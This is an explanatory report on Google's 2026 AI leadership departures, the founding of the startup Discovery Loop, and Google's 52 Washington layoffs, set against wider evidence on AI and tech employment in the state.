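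Dean moved into AI in 2011, when he helped found Google Brain, a research team working on neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. In 2012 the team trained a network on unlabelled images from YouTube videos, and it learned to recognise cats. Dean later helped develop TensorFlow, software for building neural networks, and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. He became chief scientist of Google DeepMind in 2023, when Google formed the lab by merging Google Brain with DeepMind.

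Le, another co-founder of Google Brain, is an important figure in AutoML, the attempt to automate the design of machine learning models. A typical AutoML program proposes many neural network designs, trains and tests them, and uses the results to choose the next designs. Of the four's earlier work, AutoML is probably the closest to what Discovery Loop is doing. Le also helped build the Google system that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

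Vinyals joined Google in 2013 after what he called "a quick email exchange" with Dean (Constantin, 2026, *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*). He worked on sequence-to-sequence learning, in which a network reads one string of words and writes another, such as a translation. He also worked on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Later he co-led AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, and contributed to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

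Dean and Vinyals were both technical co-leads of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Shazeer, another co-lead according to Dwarkesh's podcast page *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, had left for OpenAI in June. Gemini lost at least three of its leaders in about two months.

### The announcements of 5 August

The first public news of the day was a leadership change at Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis, the lab's co-founder and chief executive, was giving up its daily management. He became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

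Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. He had been at DeepMind for 13 years and had started its deep learning team. His new job covers the Gemini models, the Gemini app and the lab's frontier research.

Near the end of his message, Pichai said that Dean and Ghemawat were leaving to start a company, but he didn't mention Le or Vinyals. Constantin noticed that the startup's website, which went live the same day, listed all four as founders. Dean then announced the company's name on X, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026).

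Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5% at one point that day and closed down 4.03%, at $362.43. That took roughly $180 billion off the company's market value, according to 凤凰网. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) and SiliconANGLE both attributed the fall to the reshuffle. Investors learned of the changes involving Hassabis and Dean at almost the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to each.

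A Google spokesperson said the two moves were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. The two decisions could well have had separate origins. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had been discussing the new role for a long time, whereas the idea for Discovery Loop was only weeks old, according to a Wired interview with the founders that Constantin cited.

The timing is harder to explain as coincidence. Hassabis became Alphabet's chief scientist the day Google's chief scientist resigned, and Pichai announced both changes in one message. Google may simply have preferred to announce several senior moves together, which would be consistent with the spokesperson's statement.

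Observers also disagreed about how much had changed at the lab. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argued that the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three of the lab's engineers said that power was moving from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in California, where Kavukcuoglu works. They also thought the lab would lose some independence without its own chief executive.

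Google disputed this, saying that the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. Peers and the engineers could both be right, since Peers was describing who made the daily decisions and the engineers were describing how far the lab could act without Google's approval.

### Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose founding documents commit it to some benefit to the public. Its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised on the launch, described it as a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, so the structure gives directors more freedom to put science before profit but puts little pressure on them to do so.

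Discovery Loop aims to use AI to automate every step of what Dean calls the experimental loop: forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment to test it, running the experiment, studying the result and deciding what to try next. The company's lead investor explains in Radical Ventures' *Discovery Loop* that the systems should run thousands of experiments in parallel, rather than one after another as human researchers would.

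The first field is machine learning itself. An AI system might propose a change to the way a model learns, train one small model with the change and one without it, and keep the change if the first model makes fewer mistakes. This is an easier place to start than chemistry or medicine because the whole experiment runs on a computer and the results can come back quickly.

In the announcement Jacobs and Dean published on Radical's website, Dean wrote that the founders would be their own first customers. If the system finds better ways to train AI, Discovery Loop can use them to improve the system. Dean also expects the approach to help with parts of nearly all 14 "Grand Challenges" set by the US National Academy of Engineering, which include making solar energy economical and engineering better medicines.

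The venture capital firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the company's first funding round. Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Alphabet also took part. The announcements in August did not include an amount, because the founders were still closing the round.

Alphabet is both an investor and a supplier. Wilson Sonsini described a long-term partnership in which Alphabet provides cloud and computing resources, and Pichai said the two companies would also work together on a research framework for machine learning systems. Neither company's announcement gives the size of Alphabet's stake or the price of the computing. Google will share in any success the four have, and may earn back some of its investment through cloud fees.

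### The reasons the founders gave

Ghemawat gave the most specific reason. He told the Wall Street Journal that the group wanted to build things differently from how Google does now, according to PYMNTS's *Google’s Longtime AI Strategist Leaving to Launch Own Company*. He said Google's infrastructure suits search, advertising and large consumer apps, while the research infrastructure they wanted has "very different requirements".

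The company's next steps fit this explanation. Dean (2026) wrote in *Our Seed Round* that within days of the launch, the team began building its own file system, coding tools, and software for tracking code changes and distributing work among computers. People who had left mainly for more money or a rest would have had less reason to rebuild all this. Ghemawat probably objected to Google's internal software rather than its machines, because Discovery Loop still gets computing from Google.

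Dean gave the New York Times another reason: the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, which is harder at a company with public shareholders. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* took this to mean that he would have more room to focus on science. His reason fits the choice of a public benefit corporation, but Discovery Loop has its own investors, and venture capital firms also expect a return.

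Personal ties also seem to have mattered. Dean said the four had worked together for 14 to 30 years, and had been talking about the idea and got excited. An invitation from Dean was part of Vinyals's reason for leaving. Vinyals wrote in his farewell that the person who brought him to Google was now "challenging me to take the next leap".

All of this comes from people who had good reasons to be polite, because Google is their investor and supplier and criticising it would have been awkward in the week they launched. Pichai was just as friendly, writing that Dean wanted "to try something new". 凤凰网 cited unnamed sources who said Pichai had tried several times to persuade Dean and the others to stay. If that is true, Google didn't push them out, but we still need an explanation for why they turned Pichai down.

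### A bad year at Google DeepMind

The less favorable explanation is that the four were leaving a lab in trouble. Nolan's Fortune article, published five days after the announcements, gives the most detailed account of this. It draws on interviews with three current employees and one former employee, all unnamed.

Their most concrete complaint was about Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was due to be Google's most capable model. Google presented it in May and promised to release it in June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. The model was still unreleased in early August. Some people at the company told Axios that low morale contributed to the delay. Google told Fortune that the model was in testing and that the team was already working on the next generation.

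The engineers blamed the delay on Google's weakness in coding. One said that in the summer of 2025 the company had concentrated on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI's chatbot, while its rivals worked on models that could write software and carry out long tasks on their own. Google accepted that it needed to improve in these areas and said its teams were focused on doing so.

Outside measurements supported the engineers. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, said Google's best released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put Google's best models about 15 points behind the leaders on Artificial Analysis's index.

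Staff also said they were exhausted. One engineer, who had long been working 60-hour weeks, said that people burn out when every week is a crisis. Google replied that AI was an intensely competitive field and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work.

Rival companies were meanwhile offering a great deal of money. The employees said some colleagues had left for labs that were about to go public, hoping their shares would make them rich. Google had paid some staff large bonuses to stay. It told Fortune that people regularly move between technology companies, and that it was focused on attracting people who share the lab's mission.

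The best-known departures came in a single week in June, when *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported that Shazeer and John Jumper were both leaving. Shazeer helped invent the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold. The table lists the departures from Google's AI teams that these reports name.

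| Who left | Known for | When (2026) | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noam Shazeer | The transformer; co-leading Gemini | June | OpenAI |
| John Jumper | AlphaFold | June | Anthropic |
| Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel | AlphaFold | By early August | Anthropic |
| Alex Turner | AI safety research | June | Not reported |
| Dean, Ghemawat, Le and Vinyals | See above | August | Discovery Loop |

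Turner resigned over an agreement Google signed in April that lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider it. Turner had tried to enlist Dean as an ally. Fortune doesn't report how Dean responded, and Dean didn't mention the agreement when he announced his new company.

The AlphaFold researchers may have had a different grievance. The Financial Times reported in late July that DeepMind had disbanded the AlphaFold team as part of an overhaul of its research strategy, according to PYMNTS. Jumper had announced his departure by then, so people leaving may have partly caused the break-up.

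It is not clear how much of this applies to Dean and his co-founders. Fortune's article does not connect their decision to the late model, the long hours or the competition for staff, and its sources were describing the lab in general. Some of these problems are also poor explanations for why they left. They did not go to a better-paying rival, although founders can make a lot of money if their company succeeds, and starting a company is unlikely to relieve burnout.

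Frustration over Gemini is a more plausible motive, at least for Dean and Vinyals, who shared responsibility for developing it. The idea for Discovery Loop seems to have taken shape in June or July, when Gemini 3.5 Pro was missing its release dates and shortly after Shazeer's departure became known. Ghemawat's remark about Google's infrastructure could also be a mild version of the engineers' complaint that Google had organised itself around search and consumer products. But the evidence for this motive is the timing and one careful sentence in an interview. The founders' own explanation has better support because they have since acted on it.

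### Discovery Loop since August

On 2 December, Discovery Loop announced that it had closed its first funding round at $1.2 billion. More than 200 individuals invested alongside the firms named in August. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks, and Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR. Dean did not disclose the company's valuation in the round.

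The company had 43 people by then and had raised about $28 million per person. Dean wrote that thousands of people applied within 24 hours of the launch, and that the founders held more than 400 in-person interviews, mostly in a café, before they had an office.

Discovery Loop's systems had also run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", or about 42 a day since the launch. BNN Bloomberg's *AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026) describes these as runs in which AI agents work to improve the company's own models and infrastructure. This follows the plan from August, with the company as its own first customer.

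Dean didn't say how many of the loops led to an improvement or how large the improvements were, so the number of loops is little evidence of how well the method works. He wrote that the team was at least ten times as productive per person as others he had seen, "based on various metrics", but didn't name the metrics. The company has begun sharing early results with a small group of other companies. It has not yet announced a discovery in any science outside computing.

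### Gemini 4 and the predictions of decline

Some former Google employees took the events of 5 August as a sign that the company was finished in AI. Rohan Anil, a former distinguished engineer at Google, wrote in a post that Axios quoted, "Pour one out for the big G, it's so over." Peter J. Liu, another former employee, pointed out that Gemini's leaders had left and predicted that more people would follow.

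FutureSearch noted that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both taken first place on Artificial Analysis's index when Google released them, so a single release could close August's 15-point gap. Hill-Smith thought Google could do well even without the best model, because it has its own chips, a cloud business and popular products to put its models in.

Google has since released Gemini 4, which by December was among the strongest public AI models, along with the latest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Several versions came out within a few weeks, according to 凤凰网's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026). They include Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon for difficult reasoning, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen for quick, everyday programming. Google also launched a service for building AI agents on its systems. Coding and agents were the two weaknesses it had admitted in August.

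Anil's prediction therefore looks wrong so far. Liu's is harder to check. Discovery Loop may have hired some of its 43 people from Google, but Dean does not say in his post where they worked before.

Gemini 4 is a poor test of how Google will do without the people who left, though. Google had said before they resigned that training was under way, and Hassabis praised the model's progress on the day they resigned. Dean and Vinyals were leading Gemini's technical work during at least part of that time, and Shazeer may have contributed before June. The generation after Gemini 4 will be the first that Kavukcuoglu's team develops from the start without them.

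## Why were the jobs cut, and did AI have anything to do with it?

Google hasn't said why it cut the 52 jobs, so any answer is an inference. The most likely explanation is that several teams made separate, fairly ordinary decisions, such as ending a project or removing some managers. AI may have contributed, because Google is spending heavily on data centres and told some of the people it laid off in June that it was moving resources to faster-growing work. There is little sign that AI had taken over the work of these 52 people. The resignations of Jeff Dean and his three colleagues were almost certainly unrelated to the cuts.

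Google stated in its August notice that the cut did not result from moving work or contracting it out, which counts against the explanation that the jobs went somewhere cheaper. Relocation would otherwise be a reasonable guess. Google's US staff fell by nearly 14,000 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, but its parent company, Alphabet, had about 190,000 employees worldwide on both dates, so staff numbers outside the US must have grown by roughly 14,000. Google's statement covers only these 52 jobs, though, and the company could still be opening new posts abroad that it would once have opened in Kirkland.

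### The four resignations

The Next Web discussed the layoffs and the resignations together, writing that "the timing is what makes the filing worth reading". It described Google as losing the people at the top who built its AI while laying off the engineers at the bottom who ship its products. It did not claim that one event caused the other, but a reader could easily infer a causal link.

The timing and the job titles suggest that the four resignations did not lead to the layoffs. Google began telling workers about the layoffs on 8 July, four weeks before the resignations became public. The founders said in August that the idea for their company was only weeks old, so Google would have had to hear about it, decide on layoffs and choose the people almost immediately. The list of job titles in the press includes recruiters and mechatronics engineers but no research scientists, who would be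 the obvious people to lose their jobs if Google were winding up work that Dean or Oriol Vinyals had led.

The eight people in Redmond are a slightly harder case because they learned of their layoffs on 4 August, the day before the announcements, when Google's leaders must have already known about the resignations. But they got about two months' notice, as the others seem to have had, so their layoffs look like a continuation of those Google had started in July. Google's 2025 job adverts in Redmond were also for data centre robotics, which is very different work from the Gemini models.

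It is not very surprising that the layoff filing and the resignations came in the same week. Google had already filed layoff notices in California in January and cut Cloud jobs in May and June, and well-known AI researchers had been leaving since June. The timing of the filing depended on the notice law, and that of the resignations on when a startup was ready to launch.

The two events could have a common cause. A company that reorganises to compete in AI products might frustrate some of its researchers and also cut staff elsewhere. That would not mean that either event led to the other, and nobody at Google or Discovery Loop has publicly suggested a common cause.

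### Paying for AI

A more serious possibility is that Google cut jobs to help pay for data centres and chips. In July, Alphabet forecast capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for 2026. It kept that forecast in October and expected a significant increase in 2027, according to a Chinese transcript of its earnings call, 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026). It had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so the forecast implied another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months of the year.

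If each of the 52 jobs cost Google $400,000 a year in salary, shares and benefits, the total would be $20.8 million a year. That is about 0.01% of the $205 billion Alphabet would spend on data centres and equipment in a year, or less than an hour of that spending. The $400,000 figure is only an assumption, but the result doesn't depend much on it.

The Next Web made a similar comparison and concluded, "Money is not the constraint." Alphabet's profits support this. Two weeks after the first Washington workers learned of their layoffs, Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that revenue had grown 24% in a year and Cloud revenue 82%. Net income that quarter was $112.2 billion, mostly from a gain of about $99 billion on stakes in other companies, including SpaceX and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). In the third quarter those stakes lost value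 and net income fell to $26.5 billion. But operating income, which excludes such gains and losses, rose 30% to $40.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

Alphabet had less cash to spare than these profits suggest. Free cash flow is the money left after a company pays for its operations and capital spending. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reported that Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter, for the second quarter in a row. The shortfall came partly from building data centres, but Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine that quarter and bought parts for AI chips that it will sell to customers.

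Alphabet has been raising outside money to cover the gap. In its second-quarter report, Alphabet (2026) said it had raised about $49.5 billion in early June by selling ordinary and preferred shares, partly to pay for AI infrastructure. Google began telling workers in Washington about the layoffs around five weeks later. In the third quarter, Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and sold another $12.4 billion of shares. A company raising this much outside money has a reason to look for savings, even when it is very profitable.

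Comparing pay with capital spending also makes layoffs look less useful than they are. When a company buys servers, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them and subtracts one year's share, called depreciation, from each year's profit. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, $2.8 billion more than a year earlier. At that rate, executives would need to offset about $11 billion a year in extra depreciation to keep profits from falling.

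Large layoffs could noticeably change that figure. TechCrunch reported that Google had let go of between 1,500 and 3,000 engineers in 2026. At $400,000 each, 3,000 engineers would cost $1.2 billion a year, about a tenth of the extra depreciation. It could therefore make sense for Google to tell every division to hold down its pay bill, even though laying off 52 people would not pay for a data centre. Each division would then cut a few dozen jobs, and the cuts in Washington might look much like those in the August notice.

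Such a policy would affect the whole company, so Alphabet's total headcount is a useful check. The figures up to the end of 2025 come from Stock Analysis' *Alphabet Inc. (GOOG)* (2026), and the last one comes from Alphabet's first-quarter results, published in April (Alphabet, 2026).

| Date | Alphabet employees | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 156,500 | +15.7% |
| End of 2022 | 190,234 | +21.6% |
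| End of 2023 | 182,502 | −4.1% |
| End of 2024 | 183,323 | +0.4% |
| End of 2025 | 190,820 | +4.1% |
| End of March 2026 | 194,668 | +4.8% |

Alphabet is not shrinking overall. It added 3,848 people in the first three months of 2026, or about 43 a day, though some of them may have come from companies it bought. At that rate, it would have replaced the 52 Washington jobs in just over a day. It isn't spending less on staff either. The shares it gives employees as part of their pay were worth $8.6 billion in the third quarter, up 36% in a year.

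However, headcount has grown much more slowly than the business. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet had 5% more employees than a year earlier, while its revenue was up 22% and its capital spending had more than doubled. One would expect this if managers had to justify each job more carefully while the company spent heavily on computing. The fall in US staff, the spread of voluntary exit programmes and the reason Google gave for some of the June cuts in Cloud also fit this explanation.

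A general shift of money from jobs to computing is a plausible background to the Washington cut, but this evidence does not show whether it affected these particular jobs. Google has not said that it did, and a company that is careful about staff costs can still cut a job for an unrelated reason. The latest headcount figure is from March, too early to show the effect of the summer's layoffs and exit offers.

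### AI doing the work

Google might also have cut the jobs because AI could now do them. If so, the layoffs should have mainly affected work that AI does well, and the teams should have got as much done afterwards without hiring replacements. Nobody outside Google can check the teams' output, but the job titles can be used to partly test this explanation.

The jobs cut only partly fit an AI explanation. According to Sutich, most of those cut were software engineers, and writing code is one of the things AI does best. Designers and recruiters also do a lot of work that AI can help with. Engineering managers and mechatronics engineers fit less well because an AI coding tool can't supervise a team or install a robot in a data centre. And software engineers would probably have been the largest group in almost any cut at a Google engineering office, whatever the reason.

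Google uses AI to write code. In October 2024, Sundar Pichai said AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed, and the share is probably much higher now. He gave the most recent figures, which measure output, on the earnings call of 28 October 2026. He said the Chrome, advertising and search teams had used a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. Some of Google's Washington staff work on Chrome and advertising.

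If each engineer produced 35% more code, a team could write the same amount with about a quarter fewer engineers. But software companies usually have a long list of unfinished features and repairs, so they can use the extra output to build more products instead of cutting jobs. In June 2025, Pichai told a Bloomberg conference that he expected Google to employ more engineers the following year, because AI let them do more.

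Argon also came too late to explain the August notice. Google launched it in mid-October, three months after it began telling people in Kirkland that they were losing their jobs. In July, Google's AI was still behind its rivals' at coding. It would be odd for Google to start replacing its programmers with AI while its own AI engineers were complaining that the models weren't good enough at programming. Still, Google's older tools could have saved engineers some time, and managers could have cut jobs because they expected better ones.

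Studies of the wider job market partly support the idea that AI is reducing employment in software, mostly for young people. The best known is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development, fell 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

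The shortfall seems to have grown since. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August 2026 study that put it at about 19% for the same age group. The study came from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, and is probably an update of the earlier work.

The main difficulty with this kind of study is separating the effect of AI from the effects of technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic and the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022. The Stanford researchers compared workers within the same company, which removes the effect of any shock that affects all its staff equally. It doesn't remove the effect of a shock that falls mainly on young programmers, such as a decision to stop hiring graduates after overhiring.

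In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had not measurably changed pay or hours in any of the 11 occupations they studied in Denmark, including software development. They surveyed 25,000 workers about their chatbot use and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. They could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time. But the surveys were from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could carry out long programming tasks, so the findings may not apply to 2026.

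More recent evidence from the investment bank Goldman Sachs falls in between. Its economists estimated in June that AI was reducing US employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, after allowing for jobs gained (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). They also found that, outside manufacturing, job growth is weaker in parts of the economy that use more AI. In August the bank described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*), although a later memo described signs of them in finance, telecoms and administrative services.

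Wilkins doubts that automation alone explains the cuts, because there is little evidence that AI has made workplaces more productive. He cites an analysis by ActivTrak, a company that monitors office work, in which people who used AI worked 90 minutes a day longer than people who didn't. That is a weak argument against automation, since people with more work may be more likely to use AI.

None of these studies can show what happened to 52 people at one company. The Stanford findings would be most relevant if the 52 were mostly in their early twenties. Their ages aren't public, but several of their job titles suggest an older group. Engineering managers normally have years of experience, and Google's 2025 advert for a mechatronics engineer asked for at least three years.

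The state of Google's business also counts slightly against this explanation. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported a finding by Goldman economist Joseph Briggs that companies have tended to save layoffs from automation for economic downturns. A month later, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described a job market in which employers were hiring and firing few people. Google was growing fast in the summer of 2026, so it was under less pressure than most companies to replace staff with software. But a company that builds AI might not follow the usual pattern.

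### Ordinary reasons

Large companies often lay people off for reasons unrelated to new technology, such as cancelling products, merging overlapping teams or deciding they have too many managers. Google was making such cuts before AI could write much useful code. Alphabet announced 12,000 layoffs in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT was released. The company had added nearly 34,000 people in 2022.

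Some of the job titles in the August notice fit this kind of decision well. Google cut the number of managers of small teams by 35% in the year to August 2025, so cutting engineering managers in 2026 would continue that reduction. Companies often cut recruiters early when they plan to hire less. Alphabet's total headcount was still rising in early 2026, but Google's US workforce had been falling for years, and recruiters in Kirkland and Seattle may have been hiring mainly for US offices. GeekWire listed both groups but didn't say how many people were in either, so they could make up a large share of the 52 or only a few.

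The timing and locations of the cuts also suggest several small decisions. Google cut 49 office jobs across seven buildings and told people over four weeks. If it had been closing one large project, it would more likely have told everyone at once, and most of them would probably have worked in the same place. The eight people cut in Redmond, however, may have belonged to a single team that Google was closing or shrinking, since they all worked in one building, heard the news on the same day and had the same separation date.

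The evidence that the jobs were cut for ordinary reasons is circumstantial. No report names a cancelled project, and nobody has published an account from any of the 52 workers. Ordinary reasons are the best explanation mainly because they are common and fit the details of the notice.

They are also compatible with the explanation about money. If Google's leaders decide to spend more on AI, the head of another product may get a smaller budget and drop a project. The people on it would be told, correctly, that their project had ended, but it would also be true that they lost their jobs because of spending on AI. Outsiders would need to see Google's internal budgets to tell how often this happens.

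### What employers say about AI and layoffs

A statement from Google would not have settled the question, because the reasons employers give for layoffs are not very reliable. The national figures on layoffs due to AI also depend on those reasons.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg explains that the count includes only layoffs that a company announced and attributed to AI. It leaves out jobs lost when a company stops hiring or doesn't replace people who leave. It would also leave out Google's 52 job cuts, even if AI caused them, because Google gave no reason. Faisal also points out that Goldman hasn't shown how it counts these layoffs.

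Monthly figures give another reason to doubt employers' explanations. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts announced layoffs. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 of them in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable in those five months, so the drop must have other causes. A few very large announcements can dominate a single month, and companies may also have changed the reasons they gave. By autumn, the reason employers had given most often in 2026 was market and economic conditions.

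Companies have reasons to exaggerate the role of AI in job cuts. A chief executive who says AI has made staff unnecessary sounds more forward-looking than one who admits to hiring too many people or losing customers. Google would have an extra reason, because it sells AI tools to businesses that hope to save on labour. More than half of the US-listed technology companies that reported third-quarter results mentioned AI and labour together on their earnings calls with investors.

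Employers also have reasons not to mention AI. Blaming it for layoffs can anger the remaining staff and attract attention from unions and politicians. That risk was especially high for Google in July, when more than 4,500 people had signed a petition for job security. Even an honest company might not know whether AI was the reason, if a manager cut a post partly because of a tight budget and partly because the team was getting more done with AI. The company could truthfully give either explanation. Andy Challenger, whose firm keeps the count, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles".

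Since March 2025, New York has asked employers on its layoff notice form whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the job losses. Employers who say yes must name the technology. In the first months, none said yes. New York may have asked too early, or employers may be more willing to attribute job cuts to AI when speaking to investors than on a government form. Washington's law does not require this disclosure, so Google did not have to say in its August notice whether automation contributed to the cuts.

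## How does the cut compare with other layoffs in the state, and what happens to the workers?

Google's cut was one of the smallest technology layoffs to become public in Washington in 2026. Amazon cut nearly 2,200 jobs in the state early in the year, and Meta cut 1,395 in May. People who lose a technology job in Washington usually get about two months' notice and can claim up to 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. But there are far fewer job openings than in 2022, and people on work visas may have only 60 days after their last day to find a new employer.

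### The other cuts of 2026

In the September review of state filings and public reports, Clarridge found at least 20 announced rounds of cuts affecting Seattle-area workers since January. The article names 14 employers, and Google's 52 job cuts are the lowest figure among them, partly because smaller cuts rarely require a notice.

The table shows some of the best-known rounds. A dash means that the local coverage doesn't give the employer's reason.

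| Employer | Month (2026) | Washington jobs | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January | Nearly 2,200 | Fewer layers of management and less bureaucracy |
| Snap | April | 95 | Efficiencies from AI |
| Meta | May | 1,395 | Efficiency, and investment in AI |
| Microsoft | July | 605 | – |
| Google | August | 52 | None given |
| Zillow | August | 91 | – |
| Amazon | August | 121 | – |
| Uber | September | 93 | – |
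| Oracle | September | 359 | – |

Meta's cut was much larger than Google's, even relative to each company's local workforce. According to Downtown Bellevue's *Meta Cuts 699 Bellevue Jobs Amid Wider Washington Layoffs* (2026), Meta had roughly 8,000 employees in the Seattle region before the cut, so it cut about 17% of them, compared with about 0.7% at Google.

Meta was cutting about 10% of its staff worldwide, but its Washington offices lost a much larger share. Estimates that assume cuts are spread evenly, such as the 430 to 460 Washington jobs that Google might have cut in January 2023, may therefore be inaccurate.

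Google's mix of engineers and managers was fairly typical of that summer's layoffs, judging by the cuts closest to it in size. *Uber laying off 93 Washington state workers, hitting engineer and management roles* (Schlosser, 2026) reported that Uber's list included software engineers, product managers, data scientists and a director of engineering. Zillow, the property website, disclosed 91 job cuts in the same week as Google, and GeekWire wrote that they fell heavily on senior staff.

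The reasons employers gave are harder to compare, because "AI" can mean several things. Meta's head of human resources, Janelle Gale, told staff that the restructuring would make the company more efficient and support its investment in AI, which suggests that Meta was partly trying to free up money. Snap's reason suggests that it expected to need fewer people. The job search site Indeed, which cut 92 Seattle jobs in 2025, was talking about its product. KIRO 7's *Indeed to cut 92 Seattle jobs as parent company trims 1,300 globally* quotes the company's statement, which began, "AI is changing the world, and we must adapt".

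Some of the largest recent layoffs in the state were outside the technology industry. In late September, Maverick, a casino operator, notified the Washington State Employment Security Department that it was closing at least seven casinos with a total of 749 workers. A few days later, National Frozen Foods gave notice of 439 permanent job losses. FirstFruits, a fruit grower, listed 1,200 temporary layoffs.

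### Why the notices can't simply be added up

Adding these numbers together could easily give the wrong total. A company can file several notices for one round of layoffs, as with the 95 Amazon jobs that Bishop reported on in November. News stories also sometimes give a running total. Oracle's 359 cuts in September brought its total for the year to 850, so adding the two figures would count the September cuts twice.

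It is also unclear which jobs count as technology jobs. KIRO 7 reported that 32 of Amazon's 121 cuts in August were at a warehouse in Sumner, south of Seattle. FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon lays off 121 employees from multiple WA locations* reported that the job titles in the notice ranged from software engineers and scientists to service technicians and administrative staff. Expeditors is a freight company, but the roughly 230 jobs it cut in the Seattle area were technology jobs. A count by employer would include the Amazon warehouse workers and might miss the programmers at Expeditors.

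Three organisations have published totals, each made in a different way:

- The Employment Security Department counted at least 34 layoff notices from technology companies in the year ending 30 September 2026. They covered up to 10,506 workers, according to Clarridge (2026), in *Tech job postings plunge 44% in the Seattle area as competition surges*.
- The Workforce Development Council of Seattle-King County, a local job training body, counted 9,027 workers in all industries on notices in King and other counties between January and 18 August 2026. Of these, 6,766 were in the information sector, the official category that includes much of the technology industry.
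- Revelio Labs, a company that analyses workforce data, counted more than 11,000 technology workers laid off in Washington from May 2025 to April 2026. Only California had more, as Nickelsburg (2026), in *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country*, reported for KUOW, a Seattle radio station.

These totals overlap, so they can't be added together either. Revelio's figure and the state's are similar, but they cover different 12-month periods that share only seven months. Nickelsburg does not explain how Revelio identified layoffs or decided who was a technology worker. If Revelio relied mainly on the same notices as the state, the similarity is only weak evidence that the figures are accurate.

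The state's total is the most useful comparison for Google's cut because it covers August 2026. The 34 notices in that total averaged about 309 workers each, roughly six times as many as Google's. Google accounted for about one in 200 of the workers.

Lisa Simon, Revelio's chief economist, said that US technology layoffs averaged about 2,000 a month between 2015 and 2019 and had since risen to about 6,000. Revelio's count of 11,000 layoffs in Washington in a year works out at more than 900 a month, or around 15% of that 6,000, though the state has only about 2% of the US population. A large share is to be expected because Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters in the state and several other large technology companies have offices there.

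### Is the state's technology industry shrinking?

Washington's information sector is smaller than it was in 2022, but most of the decline happened early. The state had 175,200 information jobs in December 2022 and 160,700 in September 2026, a fall of 8.3%. In King County, which includes Seattle, Bellevue, Kirkland and Redmond, information jobs fell 12.4%. Anneliese Vance-Sherman, the state's chief labour economist, told Clarridge in September that the sector lost jobs in 2022 and 2023 and had been relatively flat since.

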